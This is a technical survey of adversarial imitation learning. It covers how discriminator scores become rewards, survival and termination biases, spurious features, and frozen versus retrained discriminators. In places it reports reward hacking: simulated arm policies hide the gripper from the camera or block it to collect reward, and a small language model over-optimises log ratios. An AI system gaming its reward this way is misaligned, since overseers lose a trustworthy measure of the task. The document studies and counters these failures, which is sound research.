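Retraining the discriminator until the policy matches the expert does not remove the incentive to loop. Suppose the match is exact, so that D = 1/2 on both of the expert's steps, and the unseen step B→A still scores 0. The expert's path now earns 1.38, the single loop earns 2.05, and going back and forth forever earns 34.8. A policy that has copied the expert perfectly can therefore gain by abandoning the expert's behaviour, so the reward does not keep the policy there. Using D as the reward also favours the loop, which earns about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the direct path.

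Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this survival bias in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They generalise the example to an expert path of any length and an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for expert actions and none for others. In this setting, looping just before the goal earns more than reaching it whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, and discount factors used in practice are close to 1.

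With log D, every step has a negative reward, so the policy in this example has good reason to take the direct path. But when the expert's aim is to keep going, negative rewards can lead the policy to end the episode early, a problem called termination bias. Suppose the expert moves between A and B forever, and the third state represents falling over. A policy that matches this expert has D = 1/2 on every step and receives −0.69 each time, for a total of −69.3. If the discriminator scores the fall at 0.01, going to B and falling over gives a total of −5.25. In state B, falling is the better choice unless its score is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰.

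The logit handles both versions correctly once the policy matches the expert, because the expert's steps then earn 0 and any departure earns a negative reward. But Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained policy, so most logits are negative at first and the policy learns to end episodes early.

Engineers sometimes want a survival bias. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for training walking robots, includes a hand-written constant reward for every time step, partly to discourage episodes from ending early. In adversarial imitation, converting the discriminator's score into a reward can add such a bonus unintentionally.

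The reward per step can also depend on seemingly harmless details such as batch composition. If the batches hold twice as many reference examples as policy outputs, a policy rewarded with the logit receives an extra 0.69 for every step the episode lasts. A Wasserstein critic has no fixed zero, so chance in training may determine whether its raw score favours long or short episodes.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into a pair of tests. Every step is worth +1 in the first, so the policy should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random behaviour on the second. Another implementation had the opposite bias. A user therefore can't tell from the name "GAIL" whether an implementation will favour continuing or leaving.

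Language models also control the length of their episodes, because an episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). A discriminator that scores only the finished response gives one reward, however long the response is. If it instead scored every token with −log(1 − D), each additional token would earn a positive reward, even if it added nothing to the answer.

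### A learned reward after the episode ends

The bias arises because most implementations implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the end of an episode. Zero is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic or DAC, learns that reward instead:

1. When an episode ends, add an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave.
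2. Mark it with an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and set all its other inputs to zero.
3. Add absorbing-state transitions to both the expert's data and the policy's data.
4. Train the discriminator on them as usual, and count the resulting reward for all the time after the episode ends.

In the original three-state example, a policy that matches the expert now has D = 1/2 in the absorbing state too. Under −log(1 − D), the direct path earns 0.69 at every step forever, or 69.3 in total. The loop earns the same except for a zero on the backward step, for a total of 68.6, so finishing is now the better choice. If the expert never falls over, the absorbing state appears only in the policy's data, so the discriminator learns to give it a low score.

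The total discounted reward after an episode ends is γ · r / (1 − γ), where r is the absorbing state's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this value directly was much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate it.

They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People gave 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely. DAC learned both tasks quickly.

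In another experiment, they replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5. The policy controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and received a reward of 0.69 for every step. It used no demonstrations and no learned reward, yet it scored about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. Reaching a third of expert performance on Hopper is therefore no evidence that a GAIL discriminator has learned anything.

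The same problem appears outside adversarial imitation. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy and stops it when it is about to go wrong. Treating each stop as the end of an episode taught the policy to avoid interventions even when the reward for interventions was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. The solution was to treat the stop as a truncation, where the recording ends but the learning algorithm still counts the value of the state that would have come next.

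### Neutral rewards and several ways to finish

An absorbing state works less well if an episode can end in either success or failure. DAC sends both endings to the same state and erases every other input there, so the discriminator can tell them apart only by the last real step. In the three-state arithmetic, that step is worth at most 0.69, compared with nearly 69 for the time after it.

Jena and colleagues proposed the logit as a "neutral" reward that can be positive or negative. They proved that if an ideal discriminator pays R for expert actions and −R for all others, neither looping nor ending early can beat the expert's path, at any discount. They then compared rewards in five small grid worlds:

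- *Empty*: reach the goal square.
- *DoorKey*: fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.
- *GoToDoor*: open the red door out of four; opening any door ends the episode.
- *RedBlueDoors*: open the red door and then the blue one; opening the blue door ends the episode.
- *DistShift*: reach the goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode.

The policies learned from 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table shows the success rate over 20 attempts for each of three training runs.

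| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The GAIL reward did almost exactly as badly as a positive constant, even though its discriminator was trained on a thousand examples of the solution. With no expert data, a policy trained on a negative constant solved *Empty* every time and *DistShift* in 65% of attempts. In *GoToDoor*, the same reward led the policy to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. DAC scored 26% on that task, as expected from a policy that can't tell a good ending from a bad one.

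The logit has the best results, but its lead over log D is at most 12 percentage points and is based on three training runs. The DAC in the table is also Jena and colleagues' own version, which uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original. The collapse of the always-positive reward is much better supported than the ranking of the others.

The proof also relies on equal and opposite rewards, which a real discriminator doesn't provide. If the discriminator confidently classifies nearly everything an untrained policy does as coming from the policy, the logit is negative almost everywhere and acts much like log D.

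### What half a million agents showed

Orsini and colleagues compared these rewards while randomly varying dozens of other settings, so their results depend less on one favourable configuration. They used ten simulated tasks with 11 demonstrations each. They reported each reward's performance at the 95th percentile of its configurations, which is roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

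In five of the tasks, episodes could end early, and longer episodes went with better behaviour because the robot had stayed upright or kept hold of a pen. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other rewards on these tasks, but adding one removed its advantage. Orsini and colleagues concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

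With the absorbing state in place, the logit did best on every task whose demonstrations came from trained policies, with log D slightly behind. FAIRL did so badly in the first round that it was dropped from the main experiment. The suspected cause is its exponential term, which can produce enormous rewards.

On the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, −log(1 − D) did best. Survival bias can't easily explain this, because the policy's episodes on those tasks always lasted 200 steps. The human demonstrations varied in length, so the policy may have been unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the Jensen-Shannon divergence works better when an exact match is impossible because it never exceeds log 2, whereas the reverse KL divergence can be infinite. This is plausible, but two tasks are not enough to establish it.

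### Capping very large rewards

A reward can be unbounded even when the corresponding divergence is bounded. The GAIL reward is 0.69 at D = 0.5, 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 13.8 at D = 0.999999, so a few steps that the discriminator wrongly scores close to 1 can dominate training.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied GAIL with deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state and need far less experience to train. The policy's gradients exploded in four of 11 runs of one such algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker. In several failed runs, the discriminator had become almost certain that the policy's behaviour was the expert's.

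Their remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5, which affects only scores above about 0.993. On three simulated robots, the capped version failed in fewer runs and varied much less between them. In a broader comparison, Orsini and colleagues found that clipping helped FAIRL considerably and −log(1 − D) slightly, but did not help log D or the logit.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the logit is safer because a narrower range of scores produces an extreme reward. That is true, but the difference is tiny. The GAIL reward passes 5 at D = 0.99326, and the logit passes it at D = 0.99331. If the logit does make training more stable, there is probably another reason. Capping the GAIL reward also doesn't change its sign, so it still rewards a policy for staying alive.

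### A conversion found by automated search

People derived the standard conversions from known divergences, but a program can also search for a formula that trains good policies. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started with four existing rewards and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones. They trained a policy with each candidate on a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders* and kept the candidates whose policies came closest to the expert's behaviour, measured by Wasserstein distance. After three hours and 200 candidates, the best was

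r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

The sigmoid of ℓ is D. The other factor, including the 0.5, is a steeper S-shaped curve, so the reward stays between 0 and 1 but falls quickly for behaviour unlike the expert's. Chirra and colleagues found that logits near −2 were typical of nearly random play. At a logit of −1.8, the new reward is only 1.5% of its value at D = 1/2, compared with 22% for the GAIL reward and 28% for D.

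On the game used for the search, the new reward brought policies 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did and raised their scores by 12.5%. It also beat the older rewards on two other games. On five simulated robots, it had the best average score but a slightly lower median than the logit. In separate tests of its components on *Space Invaders*, D did worst.

How the new reward compares with GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised. With spectral normalisation, which limits the network's weights, the new reward averaged 0.80 across the three games and GAIL averaged 0.32, where 1 is expert performance. GAIL did better with no regularisation, averaging 0.85 to the new reward's 0.80, and also under one of the other three regularisation methods.

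The tests also favour a positive reward, because an episode in these games ends when the player loses, and the robot episodes had a fixed length. Chirra and colleagues attribute the logit's poor results on the games to mostly negative rewards, which encouraged early endings. The new reward would still fail the three-state test, because with a perfectly matched policy the direct path earns 0.50 and the loop earns 0.74.

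### A constant-reward control

Because a policy can perform well on the sign of its reward alone, anyone testing a discriminator should also train a policy on a constant reward. This control replaces D with 1/2 and keeps the same environment, termination rules and reinforcement learning algorithm. The difference between the two results estimates what the discriminator contributed. In Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, policies trained on log D and on its constant both solved *Empty* every time, so that task gives no evidence that the discriminator helped. On *DoorKey*, policies trained on the constant reached 25% and those trained on log D reached 100%, so the discriminator clearly helped.

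For the logit reward, D = 1/2 gives a reward of zero, which doesn't reproduce the negative rewards of early training. A better control is to use the average reward the policy received, and to try a positive and a negative constant as well.

This control is still necessary with an absorbing state. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, termination rules contain information about the task. In some standard benchmarks, a method needs to learn only one bit, whether the reward is positive or negative. Absorbing states let every method exploit that information equally but don't remove it.

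The library therefore blocks training of GAIL, AIRL or preference-based rewards by default on tasks with variable episode lengths. Its developers recommend fixed-length episodes, in which a constant reward gives the policy nothing to optimise. Chirra and colleagues tried these in their games but dropped them because performance fell significantly. The documentation also allows an exception for tasks where the way an episode ends reveals little about the goal, such as a robot learning to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over.

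## Choosing what the discriminator sees

A constant-reward control shows whether a discriminator contributes anything to training, but not whether that contribution is relevant to the task. Its relevance depends largely on the discriminator's inputs.

### How the score drifts away from the task

Suppose human operators teach a robot arm to hold a block, and the block is in the gripper in 60% of the expert's frames. A shadow appears in 80% of the expert's frames but only 40% of the policy's, because somebody moved a lamp between the recordings. If the shadow and the block are independent, an optimal discriminator's logit is the sum of a block term and a shadow term. The table shows how much difference each term makes as the policy improves.

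| Policy frames with the block in the gripper | Logit gained by holding the block | Logit gained when the shadow is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.00 | 1.79 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 60% | 0 | 1.79 |

At first, the discriminator relies mostly on the block to tell the policy from the expert. By the time the policy holds the block in 30% of frames, the discriminator relies more on the shadow, and once the policy holds the block as often as the expert does, only the shadow distinguishes them. Żołna and colleagues describe this shift as a fundamental problem of adversarial imitation.

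A partial difference like this one does limited harm. Holding the block continues to raise the logit until the policy matches the expert, and a shadow that comes and goes regardless of the arm's actions only adds noise. A spurious feature does more harm when it separates the two sets completely. If every expert frame had the shadow and no policy frame did, the density ratio would be 0 for every policy frame, whether or not the arm was holding the block.

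Żołna and colleagues simulated this extreme by replacing the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every frame from the arm. On a plain lifting task, the arm still earned about half as many points as it did with their own method. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also replays the demonstrations, so the policy could learn from the 1s attached to them. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, the arm earned fewer than 5 points out of 200 under the same rule.

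### Features the policy can copy and features it can't

Human operators sometimes pause to think about their next move. A policy that pauses in the same places looks more human and collects more reward, but the pauses don't help with the task. (Policies trained on preference reward models often write longer answers for a similar reason.) If the discriminator keeps retraining, this incentive disappears once the policy pauses as often as the operators do. But the policy cannot remove differences in lighting or starting positions, so these features can dominate the score for the rest of training.

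Actions are a common source of copyable differences. Orsini and colleagues found that showing the discriminator actions as well as states helped on most tasks with demonstrations from trained policies, but hiding the actions worked better with human demonstrations. They suspect that the fixed episode length forced the policy to make the same movements at a different speed from the human operators. If so, its actions could never match theirs.

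A mismatch in speed was much larger in *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), which tested GAIL on a simulated tabletop game in which magnets move pegs around a board. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second. The GAIL policy could command up to 1.0, and did so on 99.65% of its steps. It played badly and drifted passively towards the centre of the board. To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's score rose steadily as the peg came closer to the ball, which is sensible, but only from 0.50 to 0.52.

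They suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two sets by the size of the actions alone. This doesn't fit its accuracy very well, because speed would have allowed nearly perfect classification and the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. They had paused its training whenever its accuracy on the policy's output passed 75%, so it may have learned little about either speed or the ball. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the discriminator should not have been given data from an expert and a policy with different speed limits.

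The benefits of removing inputs from the discriminator are easy to overstate. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to put objects on a plate, using recorded trajectories from a stronger model. When the discriminator saw states and actions, its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps, but the robot's success rate was 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before training. They later restricted the discriminator to eight joint positions, but the first completed run with this input still scored 26.2%. The success rate rose substantially only after they also raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold, reaching 76.6% in their best run, so the narrower input may have been necessary but was not enough on its own.

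But the narrower input of joint positions doesn't include the object's location, so this discriminator can fail to distinguish an arm that makes the right movements with an empty gripper from one that carries the object to the plate.

### Spare blocks and a different gripper

The robot-arm experiments of Żołna and colleagues are the most direct study of spurious features in a discriminator. They used two simulated arms, with cameras that captured the table at 64 by 64 pixels. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the arms with a motion controller. Each episode lasted 200 steps and earned a point for every step on which the task was complete. These points were used only to evaluate the policies.

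In one experiment, the arm had to lift a red block while a blue and a green block lay nearby. The demonstrations looked no different from the arm's own episodes. But with only 100 demonstrations, the discriminator could reach perfect accuracy by memorising their starting layouts, and two further tests indicate that it did. It scored the demonstrations it had trained on near 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5, so it classified human operators as the robot. The arm also learned much better when its training episodes started from layouts copied from the demonstrations, which prevented the discriminator from using the layout to tell the two apart.

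Behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator, did about equally well with and without the spare blocks, so the extra objects probably did not make lifting itself harder.

The gripper experiment tested a kind of difference that more demonstrations could not fix, as when a real robot gets scratched or worn after the recordings. GAIL's performance fell even though the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the discriminator's images. When they combined the gripper change with the spare blocks, GAIL didn't learn to lift at all.

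### Constraining sets and early stopping

TRAIL gives the discriminator examples of differences it should ignore. The designer collects two constraining sets, one from the expert's setting and one from the policy's, that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. Running a random policy in both settings would produce such data. An easier source is the first few frames of each episode, before the operator or the arm has done anything useful.

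At each update, TRAIL measures the discriminator's accuracy on equal numbers of frames from the two constraining sets. It then maximises

G(expert, policy) − [accuracy ≥ ½] · G(constraining expert, constraining policy)

G is the discriminator's usual loss with the sign reversed. The bracket is 1 if the accuracy is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore trains the discriminator to misclassify frames that contain no task behaviour, until its accuracy falls below one half and the term disappears. The discriminator can't do well on both terms by using the gripper's colour, because the colour is just as visible in the first frame as in the last.

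The designer doesn't need to know which features are spurious. Early frames and frames from a random policy worked about equally well. Using 1 to 20 early frames per episode also worked, and performance gradually declined beyond 20.

TRAIL also ends the policy's episodes early, restarting when the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. If episodes stop early enough that the arm doesn't often succeed, lifted blocks still appear mostly in the demonstrations. Stopping at a fixed step can also work well, but the best step varies by task.

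The next table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that has the same early stopping, so the constraining sets are the only difference. The numbers are the best average scores in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation here means randomly changing the colour, cropping and rotation, adding noise and occasionally removing a camera.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
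|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift with spare blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift with spare blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

On the plain task, constraining sets made no difference as long as the images were augmented. With the spare blocks, constraining sets raised the score from 30 to 180, but only when combined with augmentation. TRAIL also did better than the human operators when the gripper's colour differed, and it matched them on four other tasks, including stacking and insertion.

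Constraining sets only stop the discriminator from using differences that appear in them. An operator's habit of hesitating just before the grasp doesn't appear in the first ten frames, so the discriminator can still use it. The sets can also cause harm if they contain something relevant to the task. For example, if the human demonstrations began with the block already in the gripper, the reversed loss would train the discriminator to ignore whether the arm was holding it.

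### Augmentation and gradient penalties

Data augmentation relies on the designer being able to imitate the irrelevant difference. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, tested this with expert videos whose lighting didn't match the policy's. They used an encoder network to compress each short sequence of frames into a code, and gave the discriminator only these codes. They trained the encoder to produce similar codes for two randomly brightened versions of the same sequence and different codes for different sequences.

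Policies trained this way scored 895 on average. Two earlier methods that used the same brightness changes but lacked the rule about similar codes scored 65 and 18. When the mismatch went beyond lighting, the new method averaged 509, with a wide spread between runs, and the other two averaged 206 and 122. Showing a network altered images was not enough in these experiments. The choice of alterations also mattered, since a generic mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes did poorly even on the easier lighting problem. Giammarino and colleagues name the need for well-chosen alterations as the main limitation of their method.

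Gradient penalties can be used without knowing what the spurious difference is, because they only limit how steeply the discriminator's score can change. They help when the discriminator needs a steep score to use a spurious feature, such as the few pixels that distinguish a memorised layout from a new one. As with the Wasserstein critic, they work poorly against a change in lighting, which alters every pixel.

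Orsini and colleagues compared seven ways of regularising a discriminator. Spectral normalisation worked best overall, and gradient penalties did no better than dropout or weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning. Regularisation hardly mattered on the four easiest tasks. It mattered more with human demonstrations, where smaller discriminators also worked better, probably because human quirks are easier to overfit. The tasks had no deliberate mismatch in appearance, so the comparison is better evidence about overfitting than about systematic differences.

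### The variational discriminator bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much information about the input can reach the discriminator's final layer. An encoder turns each input x into a noisy code, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread. The classifier sees only the code. Training minimises

L(D) + β · ( E[KL(code distribution for x ‖ standard bell curve)] − I )

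L(D) is the ordinary discriminator loss and I is the information budget. The KL term is an upper bound on how much information the code carries about the input, and β rises automatically whenever that term exceeds the budget. Adding noise to the code alone works less well because, without the KL term to penalize large signals, the network can make its signals so large that the noise no longer matters.

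Identifying an item's source with certainty takes one bit of information. Peng and colleagues used a budget of 0.5. If that figure is in bits, no classifier working from the code can be right more than about 89% of the time, so the discriminator can't become perfectly confident about the codes it trains on.

In tests of the method, a simulated humanoid learned each skill from one motion-capture recording. The table shows the average joint-angle error in radians, so lower is better.

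| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by about half or more on every skill except running. In another experiment, where the humanoid had to learn to run from a video, only the version with the bottleneck succeeded. Maps of the pixels that influenced its discriminator's score showed coherent patches around the character's body, while GAIL's maps had less structure.

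This is good evidence that the bottleneck makes training work better, but it doesn't show that the method removes spurious features. The videos were mostly of synthetic scenes, and nobody had deliberately added an irrelevant difference to them. The bottleneck limits only how much information the encoder passes on. Since the encoder also trains to lower the classification loss, it should keep whatever separates the two sets using the least information. If the gripper in the demonstrations differs from the policy's, that could well be the gripper's colour.

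### Treating the policy's output as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil attribute the problem to labelling even the policy's successful attempts as negatives. They instead treat the policy's output as an unlabelled mixture of successes, which make up a fraction η, and failures.

Nobody knows which attempts failed, but the loss on the failures can be estimated without knowing. Suppose every attempt gets the label 0. The average loss over the policy's output is then η times the loss on its successes plus (1 − η) times the loss on its failures. If the successes look like the expert's demonstrations, the demonstrations can stand in for them:

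(1 − η) · loss on failures = loss on policy output − η · loss on demonstrations

The full objective adds the usual loss for labelling the demonstrations 1, weighted by η. The true loss on failures can't be negative, so if the estimate falls below a small negative threshold, the discriminator is overfitting, and the next update pushes in the opposite direction. This stops the discriminator from scoring all demonstrations near 1 and all policy output near 0.

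On a task of lifting a toy banana with a simulated arm, this version learned faster than GAIL with heavy augmentation and came close to the expert. GAIL's discriminator recognised fewer new demonstrations as training went on, while this version's continued to recognise all of them. Orsini and colleagues later found that the same loss was the best regulariser on their two tasks with human demonstrations.

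The method depends on η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose the value by trial and error. The discriminator classified nearly everything as failure when η was low and as success when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best in the lifting task. They report that some overfitting remained and that performance on the manipulation tasks eventually levelled off and declined.

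A different gripper breaks the assumption behind the formula, because the policy's successes then don't look like the demonstrations. Xu and Denil tested a milder mismatch, with cubes as the irrelevant objects in the demonstrations and longer blocks in the policy's environment. Their method still beat GAIL. The reversed update probably explains this, since it forces the discriminator to give some policy output a high score even if the shapes reveal its source. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the successful attempts will get the high scores.

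They also used the idea to restrict a reward model trained on states with known rewards. In the lifting task, a policy learned to drop the banana and move the gripper out of the camera's view, where the model still predicted a high reward. In a stacking task, a policy blocked the camera. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models did not reliably prevent such exploits. A second classifier, trained with the known states as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled, set the reward to zero for unfamiliar states, so the reward vanished as soon as the gripper left the view.

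### Causal invariance

A spurious feature might separate the two sets in one laboratory but not in another. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to exploit this. Multiply the discriminator's logit by a number w, which is normally 1, and ask in each setting whether a slightly different w would lower the loss. Their penalty is

λ · ( slope of the loss in setting e with respect to w, at w = 1 )²

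Suppose one laboratory's demonstrations show a dark gripper, a second laboratory's show the same light gripper that the policy uses, and the discriminator relies on colour. The discriminator is then overconfident on the second laboratory's data, so scaling its logit by a smaller w would lower the loss there, and the penalty is positive. A feature that predicts equally well in both laboratories incurs no penalty.

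The method therefore needs data from several settings in which the spurious feature varies. If every demonstration has the dark gripper, colour is a stable predictor and the penalty does not reduce the discriminator's reliance on it. The method must also compute the slope separately for each setting. A discriminator that has minimised its loss already has zero slope on pooled data, so the penalty would have almost nothing to correct.

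Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit from the penalty, but their results are more mixed. In a simple navigation task, across four penalty strengths, two imitation methods and four update schedules, the penalised version beat the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 comparisons, as expected by chance. On simulated walking robots, the penalised version had the best average in 15 of 16 comparisons, including against a gradient penalty, though the results often varied widely between runs. The robот tasks had no known spurious feature and no images, so the penalty may have helped there only as another form of regularisation.

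*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) applies a related idea to a robot that learns to put a red block in a bowl. It trains features from which a statistical detector can't identify when the demonstrations moved from one group of environments to another. The resulting policy handled the shift between training and testing. Like causal invariance, the method can only remove differences that vary within the training data.

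### Can generic regularisation remove a systematic difference?

Żołna and colleagues argue that a generic regulariser can't single out irrelevant features, because it has no information about which features matter. It can only make all of them harder to use. If the gripper's colour is easier to detect than a successful grasp, strong regularisation might suppress the discriminator's use of the grasp before its use of the colour.

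This argument seems right for a difference like the gripper's colour. An optimal discriminator with unlimited data would use the colour, so the problem isn't overfitting, and methods that reduce overfitting shouldn't solve it. The experiments support this, since GAIL got worse with the changed gripper despite augmentation and early stopping. Of the general-purpose methods, positive-unlabelled learning came closest to solving the problem, but it changes what the labels mean and isn't really a generic regulariser.

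"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" extends the argument to the spare blocks, where it is weaker. The paper argues that the discriminator has to see where blocks are to judge a lift, so no generic method can stop it from memorising layouts. But the layouts don't differ systematically between the demonstrations and the arm's own attempts. The discriminator can tell the two sets apart by layout only because there are just 100 demonstrations, which is ordinary overfitting. Consistent with the paper's argument, spectral normalisation helped only slightly and still failed. However, when a very small discriminator was given the output of a random, untrained image network, and early stopping was kept, the arm did better than behavioural cloning with the spare blocks present. TRAIL, the paper's own method, scored higher still and was more stable. Generic restrictions can thus reduce memorisation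 considerably, even if they don't match a method designed for the purpose.

### A procedure for choosing inputs

These results suggest an order of work that starts before any policy is trained.

1. **List the known differences in provenance.** For robots, these include the hardware, cameras, lighting, starting positions, speed limits, episode lengths and the software that recorded the data. Processing counts too. Sohm and colleagues had no record of the human players' commands, so they reconstructed them from changes in position. A discriminator that sees velocities as well could recognise the demonstrations by how exactly the two agree.

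2. **Remove or balance each difference.** Give the expert and the policy the same speed limit, pass both sets of data through the same processing, and start the policy's episodes from the demonstrations' layouts where possible. If a difference can't be balanced, remove the input that carries it, and check that the remaining inputs can still distinguish success from failure.

3. **Collect data with no task behaviour from both sides.** Early frames are free. A random policy gives more varied data but requires access to the expert's setup.

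4. **Train a new classifier to separate the two sets.** Use the same architecture and inputs as the planned discriminator, and keep some whole episodes for testing. Splitting by frame would put the same starting layout in both the training and the test data, and memorisation would then look like a real difference.

5. **Compare its accuracy on training and test episodes.** High accuracy on both means that a systematic difference remains. Removing one input at a time and retraining should help to locate it. High accuracy on the training episodes alone points to memorisation, for which more demonstrations, shared layouts and regularisation are reasonable remedies. With 25 test episodes from each side and one verdict per episode, pure guessing gives between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time, so a result of 60% means little.

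6. **Use what can't be removed as constraining sets.** The data from step 3 is already in the right form for TRAIL's reversed loss.

A classifier that performs at chance on this data can still find differences that appear only during the task, such as an operator's pauses. To look for those, someone can pick out a few dozen successful attempts by an early policy and train the same classifier to separate them from successful demonstrations. If the classifier can tell them apart, it is using something other than success, and a person has to decide whether the policy should copy that difference.

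## Freezing the discriminator or training it alongside the policy

Even with well-chosen inputs, a discriminator's score can become less useful as a policy optimises it. A designer can train the discriminator once against the starting policy and then freeze it, or keep retraining it on the policy's new output. Freezing takes less compute and keeps the reward stable. But a frozen score is based on how the reference examples differ from the starting policy's output, and after a few hundred updates the policy may behave quite differently.

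### A perfect frozen score still overshoots

Reward hacking is usually put down to errors in the reward, but a frozen discriminator can mislead a policy without making any. Suppose the score is exactly log(p/q), where q is the starting policy, and the policy maximises it with a KL penalty of weight β toward q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution for any reward r:

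best policy(x) ∝ q(x) · exp( r(x) / β )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all outcomes. With r = log(p/q), the formula becomes

best policy(x) ∝ q(x) · ( p(x) / q(x) )^(1/β)

At β = 1 the two q's cancel and the policy matches the reference distribution exactly. A smaller β raises the density ratio to a power above 1, so the policy gives outputs with a high ratio more probability than the reference does.

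Suppose the student answers in style A 20% of the time and in style B 80%, while its teacher does the opposite. At β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 and B's is 0.8 × (1/4)² = 0.05, so A's share is 3.2/3.25, or about 0.985.

| KL weight β | Share of style A | Share of style B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 |

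The teacher uses style B a fifth of the time, but the student almost stops using it at β = 0.5. Without a penalty, the student gives only the answer with the highest density ratio.

Overshooting also magnifies an expert's faults. Suppose again that the expert makes a mistake in 1% of attempts and the policy in 0.1%. At β = 1 the policy learns to make the mistake 1% of the time, like the expert. At β = 0.5 it makes the mistake 9% of the time, and at β = 1/3, 51% of the time.

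Small differences in a continuous quantity such as length can grow just as dramatically. If the lengths of both sides' answers follow bell curves of equal width, and length is the only difference, the policy's average length under the formula is

policy's average + (1/β) · (reference average − policy's average)

If the policy starts at an average of 320 tokens and the reference averages 330, the policy ends up at 330 tokens for β = 1, 420 for β = 0.1 and 1,320 for β = 0.01. The score is correct throughout, because longer answers are more typical of the reference, but it keeps increasing however long the answers get.

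### Overshooting on purpose

Going past the reference can help if the difference between the two distributions is an improvement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning beyond Teacher* with language models whose token probabilities they could read, so they computed the log ratio directly and needed no discriminator. The student was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the mathematics teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

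The student started at 15.4% on four sets of competition problems, and the teacher scored 46.0%. The student reached 46.5% with an exponent 1/β of 1, about the same as the teacher, and 48.0% with an exponent of 1.25. Training the teacher for another 100 steps raised its score only to 46.9%, so the student's lead probably wasn't due to an undertrained teacher.

An exponent of 1.5 made training less stable and could lower the scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was optimizing for tokens with excessively large log ratios, which they call reward hacking. Answers also got longer as the exponent rose.

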